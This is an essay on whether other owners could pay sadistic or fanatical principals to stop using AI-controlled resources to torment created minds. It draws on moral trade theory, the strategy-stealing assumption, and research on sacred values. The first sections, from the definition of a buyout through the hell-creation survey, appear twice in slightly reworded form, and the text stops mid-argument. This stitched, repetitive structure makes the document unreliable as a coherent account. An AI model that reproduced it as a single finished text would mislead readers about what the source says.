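# Buying out sadistic and fanatical owners: moral trade and the incentive to threaten

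## What a buyout would be and why it is proposed

A buyout pays someone who would otherwise use their resources to do grave harm to give up some of those resources or accept a limit on their use. It is a kind of what philosophers call moral trade, a bargain that works because the two sides disagree about what is right or good. The idea matters most in a future where advanced AI has made some owners enormously rich and able to carry out almost any wish, including harmful ones.

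In a simple version of that future, AI systems do what their owners ask, and many owners divide up land, energy, computing power, and eventually other star systems. Most want comfortable or admirable things, but one owner, who holds 1 percent of these resources, wants to create minds that can suffer, in order to torment them. This owner has not attacked anybody, and the owner's AI has not malfunctioned. The other owners could try to take the 1 percent away, do nothing, or ask what this owner would accept in exchange for not tormenting anyone.

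Even 1 percent of the reachable universe would be room enough for suffering on an astronomical scale, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. That share sounds tolerable because we are used to a world in which small shares do limited damage. The essay counts three authoritarian states that fanatical ideologies clearly govern today (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan). Together they have about 2 percent of the world's people and 0.5 percent of its economic output.

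### Why the cruel owner's share would last

Competition might not wear such an owner down, judging by an argument that AI researchers developed for another purpose. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) asked whether unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that its makers did not intend, would gradually push people aside. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence useful for many goals. If people control 99 percent of resources and unaligned AI controls 1 percent, people could split into 99 coalitions, each with as many resources as the AI, have each copy whatever the AI does, and expect to end up with 99 percent. They would need aligned AI of their own, because otherwise the unaligned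 systems could out-think them in ways they could not copy. The result is only approximate. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected that human users make mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid, so an AI that respects those mistakes will fall behind. Christiano conceded a related worry, that people might hand resources to some unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

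By this reasoning, if aligned AI lets an ordinary owner keep pace with rivals, it does the same for an owner who wants to torment people, whose system can copy everybody else's strategies just as well. Owners' shares may still change over time. Christiano notes that someone who cares less than average about the long term will have less influence over it, and a sadist who wants gratification now may spend down their holding. Fanatics could instead gain share. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that they may plan further ahead than most people and want more, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, observes that patient values tend to gain ground because patient people save. Patient people can be morally driven and still have terrible values.

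### Sadists and fanatics

A principal is a person or group whose goals an AI system serves and who controls resources, called the principal's holding, through that system. A destructive principal is one who would use the holding to cause grave harm, whatever the motive. The two most important kinds here are sadistic principals, who value the suffering of others for its own sake, and fanatical principals, who treat a cause as binding however much it harms other people.

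*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means, including violence. Many fanatics will make sacrifices or die for their cause, while people with sadistic or psychopathic traits are generally self-interested. This difference matters a good deal when someone offers them money. The two types overlap, however. According to the essay, Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot all had strongly malevolent traits, and a cruel person may adopt an ideology because it gives them a justification for cruelty.

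Better AI alignment does not help with either type, because the problem is what the principal wants, and reflection can't be relied on to change that. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, a shorter essay on the same two types, says that some people with malevolent urges would get rid of them if they could, but others endorse them and regard empathy as weakness. Fanatical creeds tend to forbid the questioning that might change a believer's mind. A zealot might even want to be more zealous after long reflection, and an AI that served his reflective wishes would then serve that one.

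*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that there are perhaps 500 million to 1 billion ideological fanatics, using support for ideological violence as a rough proxy, and notes that the figure depends heavily on where one draws the line. Its survey of attitudes to punishment comes closer to measuring how common people like the tormentor in the example are. The researchers recruited 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They then counted only people who said that if hell did not exist we should create it to punish evil people forever, that the most evil people should feel unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan gave all three answers, as did between 19 and 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.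 Agreement with creating hell correlated modestly with measured sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

The survey makes it harder to dismiss the owner with 1 percent as a philosopher's invention, but it is not a count of future torturers. The researchers acknowledge that respondents were answering strange hypotheticals and that the online samples do not represent their countries. Respondents also faced no consequences for their answers.

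## What a buyout would be and why it is proposed

A buyout pays an owner who would otherwise use their resources to do grave harm to give some of them up or accept a limit on their use. It is a kind of moral trade, a bargain that works because the two sides disagree about what is right or good. The idea matters most in a future where advanced AI has made some owners enormously rich and able to carry out almost any wish, including harmful ones.

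In a simple version of that future, AI systems do what their owners ask, and many owners divide up the land, energy, computing power and eventually other star systems. Most want comfortable or admirable things, but one owner, who holds 1 percent of the resources, wants to create minds that can suffer, in order to torment them. This owner has not attacked anybody, and the owner's AI has not malfunctioned. The others could try to take the 1 percent away, ignore the torment, or ask what the owner would accept in exchange for not going through with it.

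According to the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, 1 percent of the reachable universe would be enough room for suffering on an astronomical scale. One percent sounds tolerable because small shares do limited damage in the present world. The essay counts three authoritarian states that fanatical ideologies clearly govern today (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), with about 2 percent of the world's people and 0.5 percent of its economic output.

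### Why the cruel owner's share would last

An argument from AI safety suggests that competition would not wear such an owner down. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) asked whether people could compete with unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence", the kind that is useful for many goals. Suppose people control 99 percent of resources and unaligned AI controls 1 percent. People could split into 99 coalitions, each as large as the AI's share, have each one copy whatever the AI does, and expect to end up with 99 percent. They would need aligned AI of their own, since otherwise the unaligned systems could out-think them in ways they could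 not copy. The result is only approximate. Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, objected that human users make mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid, so an AI that respects those mistakes will fall behind. Christiano also worried that people might hand resources to some unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

This reasoning applies to cruel owners as well as kind ones. If aligned AI lets an ordinary owner keep pace with rivals by copying their strategies, it does the same for an owner who wants to torment others. But owners' shares may not stay level. Christiano notes that someone who cares less than average about the long term will have less influence on it, and a sadist who wants gratification now may spend down their share. Fanatics' shares could grow instead. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says that fanatics may plan further ahead than most people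 and want more. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether the future will go well, observes that patient people save, so their values tend to gain influence. However, someone can be patient and morally driven and still be badly wrong.

### Sadists and fanatics

A principal is a person or group whose goals an AI system serves and who controls resources through it. Those resources are the principal's holding. A destructive principal would use the holding to cause grave harm, whatever the motive. A sadistic principal values the suffering of others for its own sake. A fanatical principal treats a cause as binding however much it harms other people.

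*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and are ready to use any means, including violence. Many fanatics will make sacrifices or die for their cause, while people with sadistic or psychopathic traits generally pursue their own interests. This difference matters a good deal when someone offers them money. The types overlap, since the leaders of fanatical movements have almost always had strongly malevolent traits too, and a cruel person may adopt a creed because it justifies cruelty.

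Better AI alignment does not help with either type, because the problem is what the principal wants. Reflection may not change that either. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, a shorter essay on the same two types, points out that some people with malevolent urges would get rid of them if they could, but others endorse them and regard empathy as weakness. Fanatical creeds tend to forbid the questioning that might change a believer's mind. An AI that served what a zealot would want after long reflection might serve even more fanatical goals.

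*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that there are perhaps 500 million to 1 billion ideological fanatics, using support for ideological violence as a rough proxy, and concedes that the figure depends heavily on where one draws the line. A survey in the same essay measured views closer to those of the tormentor in the example. It covered 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the inclusion criteria. Between 11 and 14 percent of these respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, gave all three of the following answers: that if hell did not exist we should create it to punish evil people forever, that the most evil people should feel unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. Agreement with creating hell correlated modestly with measured sadism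 (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

The survey can't tell us how many people would become torturers, and the researchers don't claim that it can. The questions were strange hypotheticals, the online samples do not represent their countries, and respondents faced no consequences for ticking a box. Still, the survey makes it harder to dismiss the owner with 1 percent as a philosopher's invention.

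### What makes it a trade

The general theory comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose paper *Moral Trade* (2015) defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In the main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer in the meat industry. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, thinks animals do not matter morally, and eats meat mostly because it is convenient. Without either changing their moral views, they agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to the poor. Paul's small sacrifice sends several hundred dollars a year to a cause he cares about, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

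Ord calls a moral trade pure when both parties regard the result as morally better, as Victoria and Paul do, and mixed in all other cases. If Victoria paid a stranger to stop eating meat, the trade would be mixed, because she would give up money for a result she regards as morally better, while the stranger would gain personally.

Paying a sadist is a mixed trade too. The buyers give up resources for a reduction in torment, which they value morally, and the seller gets something they prefer to the torment. The sadist may hold no moral view in favour of torment, but the trade requires only that the buyers object to it morally and the seller does not. A trade with a fanatic can be pure. Suppose the owner believes that sinners deserve torment, but would give it up for enough money to build temples because that would serve the faith better. Both sides then think the outcome is morally better,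 even though the buyers are funding the fanatic's religion.

Any type of deal has to beat the default, which is what would happen without a deal. Ord gives every available option two scores, for how good it is on the first party's view and on the second's. A party who is free to refuse will refuse anything worse than the default on their own view. If the default has scores (d₁, d₂), a deal with scores (c₁, c₂) is therefore open to the parties only if c₁ ≥ d₁ and c₂ ≥ d₂, and it is worth making only if at least one of these inequalities is strict. Ideally, the deal would also be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option is better on one view and at least as good on the other.

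In the example, the default is torment on 1 percent of everything. Seizing the holding without compensation may well be Pareto optimal, since every alternative might leave the other owners less satisfied. It still fails the test, because the tormentor does worse than under the default. Giving the tormentor another 10 percent to use in the same way fails because the buyers do worse. A deal passes only if the owner gets enough to prefer it and the buyers give up less than the relief is worth to them, and there may be no such deal. The buyers also need what Ord calls counterfactual trust, some confidence about what the owner would have done without the deal. The test also leaves out the victims, who are not parties to the deal and, in the example, do not yet exist. They gain only because the buyers care about them.

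Ord finds strikingly little trade of this kind today. Part of the reason is that it is hard to check whether people keep their side of a deal. Victoria, for example, cannot watch every meal Paul eats. Forethought expects advanced AI to remove much of that obstacle, because superintelligent systems could make contracts iron-clad and AI delegates could search at length for deals at very little cost. If most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds, for instance, the minority who did care could pay for better treatment, provided it was cheap.

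Buyouts extend this hope to owners who put positive value on suffering. The people in Forethought's example are indifferent to the suffering, as Paul is to the suffering of animals, and would lose little by preventing it. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* compares an owner who values suffering with a purely selfish one. The selfish owner might switch to a slightly less efficient way of training AI that involved far less suffering, in return for some of the altruists' resources. Altruists would have a much harder time trading with the owner who values suffering, because they want to remove the very thing that owner wants.

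### Buying a holding, restricting it, or taking it away

The other owners could buy the 1 percent outright, but the payment is itself a resource. If they pay with energy and computing power of equal worth, the seller owns as much as before and can still build the torment chambers. A purchase therefore helps only if the seller accepts payment that can't be used for the harm, or a smaller amount of something the seller values more. Such a trade may be possible. Forethought expects people with advanced technology to go on differing about which resources they want, where and how soon, so an owner might exchange a great many distant galaxies for a modest estate near the Sun. The owner would then have less, but could still use it to build torment chambers.

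Alternatively, they could buy a restriction on use, an enforceable promise not to use the holding for specified harms. The owner keeps both the 1 percent and the payment, and may use them for anything else. The promise has to cover the payment as well as the original holding, and someone has to be able to check that the owner is honoring it for as long as the holding lasts. This appeals to buyers because they need to compensate the owner only for the use they want stopped.

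Conservationists face a similar choice between purchasing a forest and leasing it. *The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad 2016) models an owner who is tempted to cut down a tropical forest and a buyer who would gain more from its survival. A lease, like a restriction on use, leaves the title with the owner. Neither market is efficient, but leasing does better if and only if the value of cutting and the buyer's cost of protecting the forest are large. Harstad uses this to explain why buyers lease conservation abroad and purchase it at home. A sadist's remote star system seems to meet both conditions, which would favour restrictions over purchases. The parallel is loose, because a felled forest is gone, while an owner can stop tormenting and start again.

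The remaining possibility is that the others stop the torment without paying, by passing a law against it or sending a force to end it. Where they can do this easily, they seem to have little reason to pay. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives several reasons to doubt that they always could, or would. Future technology may favour defence so heavily that a weak party can hold off a far stronger one, much as North Korea, with an economy of about $30 billion, deters intervention by threatening enormous damage. Outsiders may believe in non-interference, or doubt that digital minds can suffer at all. A determination to disempower every fanatic, whatever the losses, would itself make war more likely. Forethought raises a separate concern about using law, which is that a majority with the power to ban torment can also ban harmless things that only a minority values.

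Removal and payment are connected, however, because what the owner can demand depends on what happens if talks fail. An owner who expects the others to leave the holding alone can ask a high price, while one who expects a damaging siege may settle for little. Buyouts are most clearly useful between these cases, when the others could stop the harm by force but would lose more in lives or resources than the owner would accept as payment to stop.

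A buyout assumes that the owner would accept some payment. A sadistic owner may refuse because the harm is what he wants, and a fanatical one may refuse because, under his creed, bargaining over it is betrayal. Paying such owners might also create more of them. Ord mentions someone who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. An owner who had never thought of tormenting anybody could get the same idea from a neighbour's buyout.

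## When a sadist or fanatic would sell

A cruel owner has a reason to sell when somebody offers more than the cruelty is worth to them. The least the owner would accept and the most the buyers would pay are their reservation prices, and a deal is possible only if the buyers' is higher. Suppose we count resources in units of, say, one galaxy. If an owner would stop for 3 units and the buyers would pay up to 5, any price in between leaves both sides better off than no deal. If the owner wants at least 6, no deal is possible.

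Even a deal that both sides like may not reduce the torment, because the payment can fund more of it. Suppose an owner uses all h units they own for torment, then sells q of them for p units that they use the same way. The owner now uses h − q + p units for torment, which is less than before only if p is smaller than q. For example, an owner with 10 units who sells 4 of them for 5 ends up using 11 for torment.

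Buyers who offered 5 units assumed that the torment on those 4 would end. Once they consider what the payment will fund, they should not pay even 4. The condition about reservation prices still holds, but the buyers must account for the seller's future spending when they set theirs.

### Two owners with ten units each

Agnes owns 10 distant units, each worth 1 to her if she uses it for cruelty. A comfortable estate near the Sun would take up one unit and be worth 20 to her. The buyers offer her the estate for all 10 distant units. Her holding falls from 10 units to 1, but the value she gets from it rises from 10 to 20. The buyers do not need to trust her much, because even if she later used the estate for torture, she would have only one unit to use instead of ten.

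The buyers in this swap don't need to care about torment. Anybody who would rather have ten distant units than one nearby unit would offer it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, an essay on how people might pool resources for things they all value, predicts many trades of this sort. It suggests that people whose wants are soon satisfied will trade away most of their resources to people with linear preferences, for whom each extra unit is worth as much as the last. This is good only if the people with linear preferences are kind. A sadist who wants as many victims as possible would also want Agnes's galaxies, so buyers who want to prevent torment may need to make a deal with her before the sadist does.

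Bruno also has 10 units, but his preference for cruelty is linear and he can use any unit equally well, including an estate near the Sun. He will not give up his 10 units for fewer than 10, so a trade cannot shrink his holding. An even trade would leave the amount of torment unchanged, and giving him 11 units for his 10 would increase it.

Bruno might still accept a restriction on use if harmless uses are worth something to him. Suppose a unit he uses for cruelty is worth 1 to him, and a unit he uses in the best harmless way is worth a, which is less than 1. Under the deal he keeps his h units and receives p more, but may use none of them for cruelty. He agrees if a(h + p) ≥ h, so p must be at least h(1 − a)/a. If he has 10 units, he needs at least 10 more when a is 1/2, and at least 90 more when a is 1/10. If a is 0, no number of extra units is enough.

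These prices look worse for an owner with 1 percent of everything. If that owner values harmless uses a tenth as much as cruelty, the price is another 9 percent of everything. If the owner values them a hundredth as much, the price is the other 99 percent. Someone also has to enforce the restriction on the larger holding. If Bruno takes 90 units and enforcement later fails, he has 100 units available for torment instead of the 10 he would have had without the deal.

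### What an owner might prefer to cruelty

Buyers therefore have to offer something that a particular owner values far more than they do, and that is hard to turn back into cruelty. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes lasting differences between people that suggest what to offer.

One is location, as with Agnes. People may also want different kinds of resource, such as rocky planets in the habitable zone or especially beautiful regions of space. An owner who plans to torment digital minds mainly needs energy and computing hardware, so payment in beautiful regions would be harder to misuse, unless the owner could sell them. If somebody else would give 30 distant units for the estate near the Sun, Agnes would do better to take the estate, sell it, and use all 30 units for cruelty. Buyers who offer her a bargain therefore have to forbid resale.

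An owner may also be more impatient than the buyers. An owner who discounts the future at 5 percent a year would give up about 130 units due in a century for one unit today, ignoring what that unit could earn. The buyers would accept one unit of torment now to prevent 130 later, or none if the owner wanted the unit for something else. Aversion to risk could also lead an owner to trade. Forethought points out that even a very advanced society might be unable to tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious owner might exchange several such galaxies for one that is certainly empty.

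The most promising difference for trade is how quickly people's wants are satisfied. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, most people acting selfishly would presumably be happy with a galaxy or two, and some frugal ones with a single solar system. A selfish sadist with ordinary tastes might give up nearly everything they own in return for a very good life.

However, an owner with a galaxy probably has a very good life already. In a model from Forethought's essay on pooling resources, each person gets quickly diminishing value from basic comforts and steady value from simulations of themselves. With a budget of $10,000, a person spends $400 on comforts and $9,600 on simulations, because beyond $400 another dollar of comfort is worth less to them than another dollar of simulation. If we replace the simulations with torture, the owner can't be bought out with comforts,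 since they have already bought all the comfort they think worth having. Agnes is different only because she has not been able to get the estate.

This suggests dealing with owners early. Forethought notes that if people with such preferences bargained now, they might get most of what they want from goods that soon satisfy them, but once they are very rich they will want more and more of whatever they value linearly. A person of modest means might give up the right to torment anyone, on any future holding, in exchange for a comfortable retirement, but might refuse the same deal after acquiring a galaxy. However, few people would know in advance that they would one day own a galaxy and want to use it sadistically, and the promise would have to remain binding for a very long time.

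Some selfish wants are never satisfied, however much the owner has. Forethought's examples include someone who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, someone who collects galaxies for their own sake, and someone who wants more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. Such owners are hard to buy out because they want to keep everything, but they might accept limits on how they use it for very little in return. If a collector values a galaxy at 1 when he can use it for cruelty and at 0.9 when he can only own it, the formula gives a price of about 1.1 units for restricting 10.

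A sadistic owner may value each additional unit of torment less than the one before. Suppose the value an owner gets from tormenting minds on x units of resources is the square root of x. An owner who gives up the last 5 of 10 units then loses 0.93, which is less than the value of the first unit alone. Buyers could end half the torment cheaply, but each further unit would be more expensive. But if one unit were enough to satisfy the owner completely, the owner would have no reason to torment minds on the other nine, and buying those would prevent nothing.

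### Cruelty without a victim

How much Bruno would demand in return for accepting a restriction depends on how much he values the best harmless use of his resources. An obvious way to raise that value is to offer him staged cruelty with no victim, such as an AI character that screams and begs but feels nothing. If he found staged cruelty 95 percent as good as real cruelty, he would accept a restriction on all 10 of his units in exchange for about half a unit more.

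Whether he would settle for this depends on what he gets out of cruelty. Psychological research on malevolence mostly treats sadism as a source of pleasure. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, a study of leaders with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits, Althaus and Baumann (2020) describe sadism as deriving pleasure from inflicting suffering. Someone who only wants that pleasure could get it from a good enough performance. They also argue that these traits lie on a continuum, and that only a few people would enjoy watching torture, though many enjoy seeing political opponents suffer a harmless mishap. People with mild sadistic tendencies already have films and games, and would probably be content with better ones.

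The difficult case is an owner who wants the suffering to be real. This owner values what happens in the victim's mind, so the staged version is worth nothing to them once they know there is no victim. They may not even enjoy the suffering, but think the world is better if certain people are in agony, and be satisfied to know it is happening without seeing it.

We could try to separate the two types by offering to stage the cruelty and then make the owner forget that it was staged. An owner who only wants the pleasure has little reason to refuse, since the experience will be the same, but one who wants real suffering will refuse, because they would be agreeing to a future in which they wrongly believe that someone suffers. Tricking that owner would not be a trade, and it would be hard to do because the owner's own AI would presumably check whether the victims were conscious.

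Retributivists, who hold that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself, also want the suffering to be real. Religious versions of the idea leave some room for staged suffering. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that the blessed may see the sufferings of the damned so that their own happiness will be more delightful. A believer who cared only about the sight might accept actors in an artificial hell, but the blessed are supposed to be seeing justice, which requires that actual wrongdoers be punished.

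A program offered as a substitute might itself suffer, since nobody currently knows which computer programs, if any, can. The more faithfully a program imitates a tortured person, the more reason buyers have to worry that it is suffering. Buyers who insist on a crude imitation reduce that risk, but they also make the substitute less attractive to the owner.

Cruel people usually want other things too. The dark traits overlap considerably, so a sadist is more likely than most people to be narcissistic or psychopathic as well. Althaus and Baumann's Center on Long-Term Risk report, *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, lists an obsession with fame or power under narcissism and impulsiveness under psychopathy. Impulsive owners might accept a small payment now in place of much more later. Fame might take few resources to provide, since a statue on every inhabited planet takes up very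 little of a galaxy. Power is worse to offer, because an owner who wants power wants a larger holding, and the buyers would be giving more power to the kind of person Althaus and Baumann worry about.

Buyers may also misjudge which kind of owner they are facing. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on measuring dark traits, warns that people who have them can be hard to recognise, partly because the traits are compatible with moral convictions. An owner who enjoys torment may also believe that the victims deserve it, and would then object to selling on moral grounds.

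### Sellers who think the harm is a duty

In *Moral Market Design* (2019), the philosopher Sam Fox Krauss proposes a market in which people pay each other to stop behaving immorally, and separates sellers by what they think of their own conduct. In a Type 1 case, the buyer thinks the seller's behaviour is wrong and the seller thinks it is permissible but not required. Krauss's main example is a vegetarian who pays an omnivore to stop eating meat. The omnivore likes meat but does not feel obliged to eat it, so money can outweigh the reasons for eating it, just as pay outweighs a painter's reasons for staying at home. In a Type 2 case, the buyer thinks the behaviour is wrong and the seller thinks it is a duty. In Krauss's example, a member of one religion pays a member of another to convert, and each religion requires everybody to belong to it alone.

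Krauss recommends paying only in Type 1 cases, and only where the seller is morally indifferent to the behaviour. When an omnivore sells, the vegetarian thinks the world has improved and the omnivore thinks it is morally no worse, so their views together favour the trade. A believer who sells, however, thinks they have done something wrong for money. Krauss also confines the market to legal behaviour, which excludes cruelty the law forbids.

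A sadist who regards cruelty as a permissible pleasure is a Type 1 seller, and a fanatic who regards it as a command is a Type 2 seller. Other sadists think cruelty is wrong but are cruel anyway. Krauss leaves open whether we should pay people to stop doing what they themselves condemn. In practice, these sadists may be the easiest to buy out, because they already believe they should stop and the money gives them another reason to.

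Krauss's reason for excluding Type 2 cases concerns whether buyers should pay, not whether such sellers would accept. The example of the two religions assumes that the believer has a price, and Krauss accepts that some people do, even if they feel torn or guilty afterwards. It is also hard to see why buyers should let the torment go ahead to spare a torturer from acting against their conscience. For a buyout, it matters more whether someone who believes that God or history demands the harm would take the money at all.

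### Offering money for a sacred value

The best evidence comes from experiments on sacred values, which people refuse to trade for material gain. Earlier laboratory studies, mostly of North American students, found that people reacted angrily when asked to sell such a value but often agreed if the benefits were large enough. Some researchers concluded that these values were only "pseudosacred", though the scenarios were unrealistic and did not affect the students' lives.

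Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, put the question to people with far more at stake. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed the compromises they were asked about. The researchers classed participants as absolutists if they would reject a compromise however much it benefited their people. Absolutists made up 46 percent of settlers, 54 percent of students and roughly 80 percent of refugees.

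Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. The basic version asked their side to give up something important. Settlers, for instance, read that Israel would withdraw from 99 percent of the West Bank and Gaza. Another version added a material benefit, and the last instead added a symbolic concession, in which the other side gave up or acknowledged something sacred. The benefits varied between experiments:

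| Participants | What their side would give up | Added benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year for each Palestinian family for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | 99 percent of the West Bank | $1 billion a year to Israel for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
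| Refugees | The right of return | $1 billion a year to Palestine for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The added benefits made non-absolutists less hostile to the deals, as an economist would expect. They made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, even when the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity rather than money. Symbolic concessions, by contrast, halved the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three quarters. Participants who read about these concessions were not noticeably more confident that the deal would work, so the concessions seem to have mattered in themselves.

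For buyouts, this suggests that an offer of money could make a fanatic more dangerous. But Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, and nobody had the chance to accept a payment. People can be furious at an offer and take it later. Each experiment also used a single benefit, so we can't tell whether a much larger one would have been more insulting or more effective. The money was also mostly for a government, and a fanatic who owns a galaxy might respond differently to a private offer.

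Later studies in Iran gave mixed results. Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), in *Emerging sacred values*, found that some Iranians treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred and disapproved more of a deal to end it when the deal included money. The study was small and did not distinguish nuclear energy from nuclear weapons, so the group ran a larger one. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, surveyed 1,997 Iranians online, asking roughly 1,400 about energy and the rest about weapons. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes. Other versions added $40 billion for Iran or the threat of further sanctions.

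In the energy survey, 14 percent of participants said that Iran should not stop its programme however great the benefits. Adding money or sanctions to the deal made this group less willing to approve it and more inclined to predict public anger. In the weapons survey, 13 percent gave the same answer, but the additions had no detectable effect on them. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that Iranians connect nuclear energy more closely than nuclear weapons with religion and national dignity, and their participants did rate it higher on both. The sample may also have been too small to detect an effect, since only 75 people in the weapons survey gave that answer. A direct test for a difference between the two surveys was inconclusive for anger and found no difference for approval.

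The Iranian work shows that a value can become sacred within a few decades, so the followers of a new creed about which minds deserve to suffer could be hard to buy off even without centuries of tradition. The work also shows that an offer does not always backfire when people say "at no price."

Researchers in this tradition still think it often will. *What Sustains Wars*, a more recent review of their work on committed fighters, warns that programmes for buying off extremists could well backfire. Brain-imaging studies fit this view. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and polarization, reports that people showed less activity in brain regions associated with weighing costs and benefits when they expressed a willingness to fight and die for sacred values than when they did so for other values. However, the researchers had selected participants for their extreme views,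 so the finding may not apply to other people.

A survey of ordinary Israelis and Palestinians is more encouraging. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports that representative samples of both peoples preferred 55 of 256 possible peace deals, assembled from different components, to the status quo. The most popular deals included practical benefits, such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, along with access to holy sites and recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation state. This is consistent with the finding about absolutists, because the survey measured what each population preferred overall. A deal can be available to two peoples even when many individuals on both sides would call it a betrayal. A future owner with a private galaxy, though, would not have a moderate majority to overrule them.

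### What a fanatic might take instead

If money offends a fanatic, buyers might offer something sacred to their cause. In the student experiments that preceded the work on Israelis and Palestinians, people who would not sell a sacred value for money could sometimes give it up for another sacred value. A fanatic who gives up torment in return for temples makes this kind of exchange, and may not feel that they have betrayed anything. The buyers could build the temples themselves, which would also stop the payment from funding torment.

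Sometimes an apology might be enough. In a 2006 interview that Ginges and colleagues quote, the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad said that if Israel apologised for 1948, the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return. An apology wouldn't require the buyers to give up any galaxies, but it may require them to give up something they hold sacred, and many people would find it hard to acknowledge the sacred claims of somebody who wants to build a hell.

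Rival believers may make poor buyers for a similar reason. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship. Because nobody can worship both gods at once, they have less to offer each other than either could offer Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment. A fanatic might therefore trade more easily with secular conservationists than with believers in another god.

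Some ideologies leave no room for a trade. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of Nazism, which required the elimination of Jews and others it deemed inferior. No arrangement could have satisfied both the Nazis and their victims. Fanatics also tend to want as much as possible for their cause, which makes them more like Bruno than Agnes. They can also be what the essay calls "fussy", meaning they regard almost every way of using the universe as immoral, including ones that would create great happiness.

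Fussiness makes even a good swap harder, because the fanatic cares about what the buyers will do with the galaxies they acquire. Suppose that Agnes is a fanatic who counts every unit held by unbelievers as a loss of 1. Before the swap, her ten galaxies are worth 10 to her and she subtracts 1 for the estate the unbelievers hold, for a total of 9. Afterwards, she values the estate at 20 and subtracts 10 for the galaxies the unbelievers now hold, for a total of 10. She gains 1 from the swap, but would gain 10 if she didn't mind what unbelievers owned. If she minded twice as much, she would refuse. The buyers could still get her to agree by promising to leave the galaxies empty, but then they couldn't use them.

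A fanatical leader may refuse to sell for fear of their own followers. Jewish and Muslim fundamentalists have each assassinated leaders on their own side who were willing to compromise over the Holy Land. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also speculates about movements whose members compete to be the most extreme, so that anyone who proposed executing enemies when others wanted to torture them forever might look like a traitor. A leader in such a movement might want to accept an offer but be too frightened to do so. On the other hand, many members of fanatical movements are conformists or cynics, and buyers could try to pay them to leave. Advanced AI could remove both the danger to the leader and the opportunity to buy off followers, because a leader whose AI systems do all the work does not need followers.

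History offers some hope that people can compromise on sacred commitments, although in the following two examples they did so under coercion rather than for payment. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy as a defining practice until the US government pressured it intensely, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Imperial Japan treated surrender as unthinkable and fought on after losing its navy and the city of Hiroshima, but surrendered after the second atomic bomb.

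A fanatic who agrees to a price may still break the deal. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, people tend to believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises, because a fanatic who thinks you are evil has an obvious reason to hurt you and little reason to keep a promise to you. Nazi Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years after signing a non-aggression pact with it. Buyers of a restriction would want a way to enforce it without relying on the fanatic's good faith.

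## What buyers gain and why they may hold back

If Bruno owned 1 percent of everything and valued harmless uses a tenth as much as cruelty, he would want another 9 percent before accepting a restriction. Whether buyers should pay that much depends on how bad they think the torment is compared with the good they could do with the same resources. Even buyers who think the trade is well worth it may not pay, because each would rather someone else did, and because they can put off paying to prevent torment that hasn't started.

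### How much 1 percent matters

*No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay in the same series as *Convergence and Compromise*, compares futures on a scale where human extinction is 0, roughly the best future people could achieve is 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as mostly great. Suppose the other owners put their 99 percent to the best possible use while the cruel owner torments minds on the remaining 1 percent.

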